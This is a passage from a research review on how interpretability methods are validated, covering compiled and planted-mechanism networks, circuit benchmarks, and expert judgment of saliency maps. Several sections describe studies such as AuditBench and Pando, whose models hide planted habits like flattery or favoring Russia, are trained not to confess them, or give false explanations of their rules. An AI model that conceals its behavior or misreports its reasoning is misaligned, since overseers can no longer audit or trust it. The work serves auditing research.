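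The hard part is getting a network with a known mechanism. Engineers can force a model to use an algorithm they choose, but then it is no longer an ordinary model.

### Compiled and semi-synthetic networks

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network GPT-2 Small belongs to. Suppose the program reports, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled network, one layer can write a 1 at every "x" and a 0 everywhere else, and an attention head can average these numbers over the positions so far. For "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A researcher who finds that head can look up its role in the program, whereas ordinary networks have no such source code. But a compiled network isn't trained, and the compiler gives each variable its own directions in activation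 space, which training often doesn't do.

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains networks to implement a known algorithm. The researcher chooses the algorithm and assigns each of its steps to a component of the network. Training rewards the network for correct answers and for responding as the algorithm predicts when an assigned component's activation is replaced with its activation from another input. It also penalizes any effect from swapping the activations of unassigned components. Sutter and colleagues searched for a map that would make a finished network pass a similar swapping test, whereas InterpBench fixes the assignment first and trains the network until it passes.

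Even when a model's mechanism is known, the reference circuit must be checked. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, but many discovery methods select connections, so the components must be converted to connections before the two can be compared. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the 30 connections listed for one task did not reproduce what the specified components do, and that they needed 587 connections to do so. They could not resolve the conversion for another task and left that task out.

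### Planted behaviors

Researchers can also take an ordinary language model, train it to have a particular habit, and ask investigators to find the habit. The researchers then know what the model does but not how it does it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its habit. With conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals, by having another model write many varied passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into likely next words, helped little overall.

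An audit can fail even when the tool works. When agents audited models that cheat on impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the agents kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating.

A tool can also get credit for finding something that simply asking the model would have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that apply hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without one tool's output, and had to predict others.

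When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they did not, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as decision trees. The answer key therefore identifies the facts that determine a decision, but not the components that use them.

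Planted behaviors need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed, so an investigator who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

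### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses one purpose-built network and four ordinary language models, including GPT-2 Small. It has two parts, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

Only the purpose-built network, an InterpBench-style model for the Mary-and-John task, has a known circuit. Its score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen connection from outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. For the ordinary models, the benchmark measures how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's output. Let $m$ be the logit gap between two answers, $N$ the full network, $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated, and $C_k$ a circuit that keeps a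 fraction $k$ of the connections. Then

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. The two scores can rank methods very differently, as these results for the Mary-and-John task show:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
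|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Activation patching came closest to matching GPT-2 Small's output but did worse than random scores on the known circuit in the purpose-built network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second problem applies just as much to GPT-2 Small. With only one purpose-built network, we can't tell whether activation patching has a weakness that the distance score misses or whether something about that network caused the poor result.

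The other part of the benchmark relies on hypothesized algorithms. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one, and a method's score is how often swapping the supposed carry changes the answer as predicted. Distributed alignment search scored 65% on the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35% on the best layer of Gemma 2. The method may have missed the carry, or the models may add in some other way.

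*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results for ten new methods from four teams. Combining several discovery methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But none of the eight new circuit methods has a score on the network with the known circuit, so the reported gains are in controlling or matching outputs. One of the measures rewards circuits for exceeding the full model. The best entry for GPT-2 Small had an average $f$ of 2.43, so its circuits favored the right name far more strongly than the model does. For locating variables, some of the improvement came from nonlinear maps, a kind of map that Sutter and colleagues had fitted perfectly to random networks.

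### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If most circuits are judged by how well they match the model's output, it matters whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on fourteen tasks, ten of them from InterpBench. The other four, including the Mary-and-John task, used ordinary trained models with circuits that people had worked out by hand.

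They gave each circuit $S$ a faithfulness score on 100 prompts. They replaced the signals on every connection outside the circuit and measured how far the resulting output probabilities $p_S$ were from those of the intact model, $p_M$:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Higher is better. On 100 other prompts they measured $Q(S)$, the share of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. (For one task, comparing years, $Q$ was the share of valid answers.) They always took the replacement signals for $Q$ from other prompts, which they call ordinary resampling. Faithfulness *misranks* two circuits of equal size, a better one $B$ and a worse one $W$, when

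$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

They first made circuits by swapping some of the connections or heads in the reference circuit for others, so that no discovery method influenced the results. Misranking occurred on all fourteen tasks, even when $F$ also used ordinary resampling, and was sometimes drastic with zero ablation. On one InterpBench task, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, although these higher-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. This error could be detected only because the built-in circuit was known.

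They then compared circuits that four automatic methods had found. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG score connections with gradients, ACDC prunes them one by one using activation patching, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The table shows how often ordinary resampling ranked two circuits from the same method in the wrong order, and how much agreement was lost on average in those cases by choosing the better-scoring circuit.

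| Discovery method | Four tasks in ordinary models | Ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9%, losing 1.8 points | 7.2%, losing 0.3 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4%, losing 1.1 points | 2.5%, losing 0.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6%, losing 0.9 points | 8.4%, losing 0.3 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2%, losing 2.0 points | 16.2%, losing 0.1 points |

The error rate for ordinary models is high, at 13.2% to 24.4%, but the typical error is small. A loss of one point is one prompt in a hundred, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of these reversals. The larger losses came mostly from zero ablation.

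Using several scores helped less than it might have, because their errors tended to coincide. For the altered circuits, Geng and colleagues also scored each pair by the difference in logits and the difference in probabilities between right and wrong answers. In 3.3% of comparisons, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher. If the errors had been independent, the scores' separate error rates would have put that figure at about 0.5%.

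Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacement signals. The components inside a circuit still receive input from connections outside it, so replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the circuit works. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and caused a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. This corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

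That is good evidence that the replacement signals contribute to misranking. It doesn't mean they cause 96% of all misrankings, because the 100 pairs were chosen for having persistent errors, and the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit would not have computed on its own.

$Q$ is a limited yardstick because it measures behavior on unseen prompts, and a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism. On one InterpBench task, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the built-in circuit, so the wrong circuits scored higher than the right one. Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behavior, which is a weaker claim than a failure to identify mechanisms.

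### From a test model to an ordinary one

A method's accuracy on test models predicts its accuracy on ordinary models only if the two kinds of model share the properties the method depends on. These include how the network stores information, how many redundant routes it has, and how strongly its components affect one another. For example, a method that relies on each variable having its own direction could do perfectly on a compiled network and fail on a trained one where several features share directions.

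Built-in mechanisms are probably unusually tidy. Tracr keeps variables separate by design. InterpBench's training penalizes influence from outside the circuit, which discourages the overlapping routes that GPT-2 Small uses for the Mary sentence. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant behaviors may change only a small, readable part of a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones.

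In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a habit is trained into a model affects how easily it can be identified. They used seven training procedures to give small language models one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each family, they tuned the training so that the models showed the habit about equally often. They then tried to identify the habit with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on directly trained models, but only 16.3% on models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's outputs.

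Mixing the habit into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise, also tended to make it harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the usual procedure leaves traces of its training data's unnatural style. Their models had only about a billion weights, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain. But a benchmark that uses a single training procedure can make a tool look much better than it is.

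Test models can also be too damaged to provide a fair test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many of Zhong and colleagues' models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation and no longer produced written reasoning that looked like the original model's. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler procedure. In the models that regained the most ability, the logit lens also improved most at revealing the hidden rule.

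Wang, Bau and Wallace then built a new suite of models with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and found a less simple pattern. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the differences, but the work gives good reason not to assume that a planted behavior is always easier to find than a natural one.

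Zhong and colleagues argue that failing a test on a model with known mechanisms is informative because a method that struggles in a simple, favorable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. Passing is weaker evidence. Suppose that 100 of 200 methods work on ordinary models, and that the test is easy enough that 95 of those 100 pass, but so do 60 of the 100 that don't work. A method that passes then has a 61% chance (95/155) of working on ordinary models, up from 50%, while one that fails has an 11% chance (5/45).

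The argument depends on the test model being easier in every way that matters. Suppose that some peculiarity of the test model makes 30 of the 100 working methods fail. A method that fails would then still have a 43% (30/70) chance of working, so we would learn very little from the failure. Activation patching may be such a case, since it scored poorly on the known circuit but well on GPT-2 Small. Before rejecting a method, researchers should check whether it also fails on test models built in other ways.

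Researchers can make tests on models with known mechanisms more informative by building in the difficulties they expect. Someone who wants to use a method on a model with backup components could train networks with known backups, vary how dormant the backups are, and see when the method stops finding them. Passing this test would be evidence that the method can find backups of that kind, but little evidence that it can handle features that share directions, unless the test networks had those too.

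## Does an expert's approval show that an explanation is correct?

Most networks have no built-in mechanism against which to check an explanation, so many studies ask people to judge it instead. *HybridCATNet*, for example, presents a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with heat maps (saliency maps) of its decisions. Clinicians rated these maps 4.6 out of 5 on average for coherence and considered them clear enough to justify clinical assessment.

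The clinicians know about pneumonia, but a heat map is a claim about a network. This leads to an argument against using experts as a reference:

1. A radiologist knows which parts of an X-ray indicate pneumonia.
2. A heat map is a claim about which parts the network used.
3. The radiologist's knowledge supports that claim only if the network uses the parts that a radiologist would use.
4. Whether the network does so is the question that the heat map was supposed to answer.

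A radiologist's approval therefore cannot show that the heat map is correct unless we already know that the network works like a radiologist. This is true even if the radiologist never makes mistakes.

A network's accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is correct either. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, gave random weights to VGG-16, a network for recognizing objects. They then altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, until the network classified 99.96% of them correctly. The trained version classified 72.2% of ordinary photographs correctly. Wang and Wang tailored the altered photographs to the network, so such results wouldn't arise by chance, but they show that a network can give the right answers without having learned anything about the objects.

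Researchers use people as a reference in three main ways. Specialists judge whether a heat map or feature makes sense, annotators mark the words that justify a label, and interpretability researchers publish circuits that others later treat as the correct answer. The argument applies directly to specialists and annotators. Circuit researchers have studied the model itself, so their authority depends on the quality of their experiments.

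### Approved, rejected, right and wrong

An expert can approve or reject an explanation whether or not it is faithful. All four combinations can occur in medical imaging.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the experts** | Features match pathologists' outlines of prostate tissue, and removing them changes the grade | A heat map overlaps well with radiologists' boxes but poorly reflects what the X-ray classifier responds to |
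| **Conflicts with the experts** | A heat map highlights healthy tissue because a brain-tumor classifier relies on it | A blurry heat map misses a small lung lesion that the classifier did use |

The prostate features come from a grading system that is the best case for using experts. The end of this section covers that system in detail.

A heat map can agree with radiologists' annotations and still describe the classifier poorly, as *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) shows. The study measured what three classifiers responded to by covering each cell of a 16×16 grid with the image's average value and recording how much the classifier's score changed. A new method called PACE overlapped with radiologists' boxes more than the standard class activation map did, at least by lenient standards, but it matched the measured changes less well for every classifier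 and every random seed. The study therefore calls PACE "a localizer, not an explanation of the model".

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, in one dataset of brain scans, information from outside the tumor is enough to predict its type. This information is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being medically relevant. An accurate heat map of a classifier that relied on this shortcut would highlight areas that a radiologist would rightly consider medically irrelevant, even though the classifier uses them. If developers responded to the radiologist's objection by switching to a method whose maps stay on the tumor, the classifier would still be faulty, but the maps would no longer show the fault.

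*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) describes a "nightmare scenario" in which a classifier uses the right part of the image, but people reject it because of a misleading heat map. The missed lung lesion is a hypothetical example of this.

Wang and Wang think we should blame the model when an explanation conflicts with human knowledge. Their example is a model that recognizes handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixel values, so each pixel's contribution can be calculated exactly. They gave the pixel in the top left corner a large weight, the same for all ten digits. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the model's score in the pointing game, which measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, fell from 100% to 0%. The explanation was exact both times, but it explained each digit's score rather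 than the choice between digits. The corner pixel doesn't affect that choice because it raises all ten scores equally.

In this example, we can safely blame the model only because we know the explanation is exact. Saporta and colleagues point out that for a deep network, a poor match with experts may be the fault of the model, the heat map or both, so an expert's rejection doesn't show which one failed.

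### Radiologists and heat maps

Saporta and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison of heat maps with radiologists' markings. They trained networks to detect ten findings in chest X-rays and applied seven heat-map methods. Two radiologists drew the reference areas, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree.

The best combination of method and network, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, did 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap with the reference areas and 29.4% worse on how often the map's highest point fell inside them. Accurate classification did not ensure a good match. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance, but the map's highest point fell inside the marked area only 35.7% of the time. Some of the error probably comes from Grad-CAM itself, because it computes a 14×14 grid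 and stretches it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

The radiologists' outlines also differed from one another, with an average overlap (Jaccard index) of at most 0.72 for any finding. *HybridCATNet* reports an overlap of 0.81 between its heat maps and the reference areas. The two studies used different images, but it would be surprising if a heat map matched one radiologist's outline better than another radiologist's outline did.

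In newer work, heat maps still locate findings much less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference area for 57.5% of 520 findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. At one hospital, DenseNet-121 reached 96.4% for an enlarged heart, but the heart is in much the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a map that always pointed there would also score well.

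*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses controls that would catch such a map. It compares each map's overlap with the correct box to its overlap with shifted and random boxes, compares the map with radiologists' outlines, and covers parts of the image to test whether the highlighted areas affect the output. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one of these tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. A map can therefore match radiologists' outlines and also be faithful, but only covering parts of the image tests faithfulness.

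Researchers sometimes trust their own visual judgment over quantitative tests. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how quickly a classifier's prediction recovered as the most highlighted parts of an X-ray were revealed. A random map scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and ScoreCAM (0.491), although the researchers had found the Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM maps more focused and easier to explain than others. They concluded that the measure should be used with caution.

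They may be right about the measure. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered patches and on what replaces them. Wang and Wang likewise found that masking pixels in random order reduced a classifier's performance faster than masking them in Grad-CAM's order. But how the maps look doesn't show whether the maps or the measure is at fault.

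### The meaning of a neuron

People also judge what individual neurons and features mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily these judgments go wrong. They ran BERT on four collections of text, found the ten sentences in each that activated a neuron most, and looked for a shared pattern.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. In those from novels, characters took out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

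Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) but for only 4 of 29 random sets (14%), so the patterns were real. However, they also both found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences, so a pattern found in one collection often did not describe the same neuron in another. A second opinion would rarely have exposed this problem, because the annotators disagreed about only 8% of the neurons.

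Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection covers only a small part of the language. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another. For some neurons, a word did become steadily more or less common as activation rose, but often in only one collection.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that predict one specific next word and tests them on varied text. This is reasonable, since predicting a word is a narrower role than representing a topic, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron might still play that role only in certain contexts.

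Asking experts to make predictions from an explanation is a harder test than asking them to approve it, because a prediction can turn out wrong. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features from a sparse autoencoder and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgments were right for 12 of the 15 passages on which the feature was active and all 15 on which it was inactive. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so experts would probably do worse on typical features. The result is evidence that the descriptions capture when the features are active, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those features.

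*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) notes that earlier work relied on human review or annotated cells to interpret tissue features. It instead uses a gene-informed score for whether a feature tracks a cell's identity. This is less subjective than asking a pathologist, but neither method tests whether the model uses the feature.

### Words that annotators marked

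For text classifiers, researchers often compare an explanation with the words that annotators marked as justifying the label. Some also train the model to highlight the same words.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why an expert's approval can mislead even when the final classifier sees only the highlighted words. It considers systems in which a selector picks out words and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. Suppose a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A selector trained to imitate annotators could choose a label based on the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed" because that word is likely to lead the predictor to the same label. An annotator would approve of the highlight without learning that the selector had based its decision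 on "Iran".

The selector could also pass on its decision through the *positions* of the highlighted words. To test this possibility, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a system's decisions from the positions alone. For film reviews, it was right about one system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

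### Published circuits as answer keys

Developers of automatic circuit-finding methods often check them against circuits that people worked out by hand. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the published circuit for the Mary sentence "ground-truth", and *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses it to check that its algorithms find "the right components".

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compares the circuits an agent finds with circuits people have already published, and calls this check ground-truth recovery. He trained the agent to remove connections from GPT-2 Small while preserving a behavior, then tried it on new behaviors, six of which had published circuits with named components. The agent recovered every named component for four of the six, 11 of 12 for another and 7 of 8 for the last. Khadka argues that the published circuits are a good external check because people found them without using the agent's reward.

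That rules out one kind of shared error. But Khadka's agent starts from connections chosen with EAP-IG, which approximates activation patching, and human researchers also rely heavily on patching, so both can make the same mistakes. The agent's circuits are also large, with between 480 and 1,175 connections in a model that has only 156 heads and perceptrons, so they may include many of the named components by chance. Khadka's comparison with random circuits of equal size doesn't rule this out, because it tests how well the circuits reproduce the output. His stronger evidence is that removing the agent's circuits destroyed the behaviors.

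*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes the Mary circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people found it by hand and described the role of each group of heads. But the paper also shows that the circuit depends on the choice of comparison prompts. If the sentences were corrupted in another way, all four "induction" heads, which help detect the repeated name, would drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads, even though one of them ranks second with the original kind of prompt.

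When an automatic method misses part of a published circuit, either the method or the circuit could be wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that no single combination of method and measure recovered the whole Mary circuit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the circuit's output could differ greatly from GPT-2 Small's even on ordinary sentences of this kind, especially in romantic contexts. A method that better described how the model handles those sentences would score lower for departing from the published circuit.

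In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a doubtful entry in another answer key. Earlier researchers had labeled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but on 150 examples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An automatic system that withheld the label because of this behavior would be marked wrong.

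Haklay and colleagues also tested the experts' groupings of heads without relying on human judgment. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used the size of this change to compute a silhouette score for each grouping. On the Mary task, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28, so the published roles contain real information. But on three of five tasks, the best automatic grouping scored higher than the experts' grouping. Since the researchers picked the best of many runs, some of these higher scores may be due to luck.

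### Language models in place of experts

Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to interpret features instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), the medical model MedGemma describes each feature based on the images that activate it most, and a test measures how highly the true description ranks among five candidates. *MedSAE* (2025) also uses MedGemma to name features but says that medical experts still need to validate the names.

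Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, used GPT-4 as the expert for text classifiers. They gave it a text and its label and asked it to rank the words by importance. On a sample of sentences, its rankings correlated with one human researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86, so they let it rank the rest.

GPT-4 and two attribution methods, LIME and Shapley values, reportedly shared over 60% of their top four words. But the sentences averaged only seven to nine words. Two random choices of four words from a sentence of that length would share about half, so the agreement is only modestly better than chance.

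Lu and Ma also tested each method by replacing its top-ranked words with blanks. For posts from online newsgroups, replacing GPT-4's choices lowered the logarithm of BERT's probability for its original answer by 3.27 on average. The drop was 5.97 for Shapley values and only 0.96 for integrated gradients. GPT-4 never saw BERT's activations, yet it identified the words that affected BERT's answer better than integrated gradients, which did use them. This is probably because BERT identifies topics from much the same words as people do. Lu and Ma could establish that GPT-4's guesses were good on this task only by testing BERT.

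Another weakness of using a language model to grade circuit explanations is that it may already know the published answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran its own experiments on circuit components, and had GPT-5 match its explanations to those of human researchers. The agent did fairly well. But when asked directly, Claude could recite the Mary circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads, and GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing it. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task.

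To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its performance barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that Claude was using the results to some extent, but below 70% it may have either still seen the pattern or drawn on memory. The scores also did not distinguish the agent from a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that strong models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly, which a judge that reads only the final explanation would miss.

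### When approval carries weight

Defenders of expert judgment can reply that we often know something about how a model works before asking the expert. By the argument at the start of this section, approval cannot prove that an explanation is faithful, but it can still be evidence. Approval multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by the chance that an expert approves of a faithful explanation, divided by the chance that an expert approves of an unfaithful one. This is the same odds formula used earlier for agreement between methods.

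The chance of approving a faithful explanation is high only if the model tends to reason as experts do. The chance of approving an unfaithful one is high if a plausible result is easy to get by accident. With invented numbers, and starting from a 50% chance that the explanation is faithful:

| Model and match | Approval if faithful | Approval if unfaithful | Chance of being faithful after approval |
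|---|---|---|---|
| Model often reasons like experts, vague match | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Model seldom reasons like experts, vague match | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Model often reasons like experts, specific match | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Model seldom reasons like experts, specific match | 30% | 5% | 86% |

An expert's approval adds little evidence that an explanation is correct when the explanation only vaguely matches expert reasoning. A heat map that covers both lungs, for example, will look sensible whatever the network did. If the model usually takes shortcuts, approval of a vague match is evidence against the explanation. Approval of a specific match is much stronger evidence, even for a model that seldom reasons like an expert, because a heat map that marks a single small nodule is hard to produce by accident. It is easier to produce with a method like PACE, which is good at finding abnormal areas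 regardless of what the classifier uses.

Researchers can estimate how often people approve unfaithful explanations by using null models or controls such as Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions. In that study, people found patterns in 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, so finding a pattern in a neuron was no evidence that it was a special unit of meaning.

Training a model on concepts defined by experts can also make their approval more informative. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts, such as "consolidation" in a lung, and then computes its diagnosis from those scores alone, so the diagnosis is guaranteed to depend on them. Radiologists can then judge whether the score called "consolidation" really tracks consolidation. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) compares a model's most important concepts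 with those in the radiology reports. A radiologist-guided model captured the largest share of reported concepts when only the top few counted. Short lists are the better test here because there are only 11 concepts, and five chosen at random would capture 45% of those reported. A score might still carry hidden information besides the concept, as highlighted words can in Jacovi and Goldberg's systems.

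For other models, researchers can test case by case whether the model uses the evidence that experts identify. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) edits the regions that experts marked on each X-ray and keeps only the cases in which the edit changes the model's answer. In those cases, the experts' markings are a reasonable reference for heat maps. But this selection removes the cases in which the model relied on something else entirely, where a heat map would be most needed.

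*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) tests features based partly on expert-defined concepts by using them to grade prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the cancer by the arrangement of its glands, from pattern 3 to the more aggressive patterns 4 and 5. The system describes tissue with 2,048 sparse autoencoder features, 69 of which were trained to align with pathologists' outlines of six gland structures. A separate network uses all 2,048 features to assign the patterns.

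Training rewarded the 69 features for matching the outlines, so the match is not evidence that the grading network uses them. To test whether it does, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the features to zero. Removing the features for pattern 3 eliminated 97.6% of the network's pattern 3 calls, and the corresponding figures were 48.7% for pattern 4 and 89.9% for pattern 5. On a subset of 100 slides, removing any one of 20 random sets of unnamed features reduced the calls for each pattern by at most 15%. Counting the tested features, there were 21 sets, and ranking first among them corresponds to $p = 1/21$, or 0.048.

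This is good evidence that the network uses the named features, although the comparison may overstate their importance. The random sets had the same number of features and were active equally often, but not necessarily as strongly, and the 69 named features account for 42% of the total activation in typical tumor tissue. The individual names are also less certain than the overall effect. Removing the five features for comedonecrosis, a kind of dead tissue, eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls, but only one of the five was more closely associated with comedonecrosis than with the other structures.

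Half of the pattern 4 calls remained, so the named features only partly explain those calls. For pattern 5, a map built from the named features matched pathologists better than the grading network did. On 143 tissue samples of a kind the network had not trained on, the map scored between 0.915 and 0.980 against different pathologists, and the network scored between 0.599 and 0.689. The features contained evidence for pattern 5 that the network did not use, so a pathologist who approved of the map would have overestimated the network's grading.

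## What can experts contribute if they cannot be the reference?

Experts can only recognize what they already know, and some networks may have learned things that nobody knows. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, trained by playing against itself without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any person. If its network contains an idea that no grandmaster has had, grandmasters cannot confirm it by recognizing it, but they may be able to learn it, and researchers can measure whether they do.

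### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four players. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that its search had considered. They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations along which the chosen line scores higher at every step:

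$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ for those at the same point in a weaker line. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. The chosen line has to score strictly higher somewhere, because otherwise $v=0$ would satisfy every condition. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves.

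Many directions found this way represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, whose moves matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

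They then scored novelty by rebuilding $v$ from $k$ directions that describe human grandmasters' games ($u_i^{h}$) and from $k$ directions that describe AlphaZero's own games ($u_i^{a}$):

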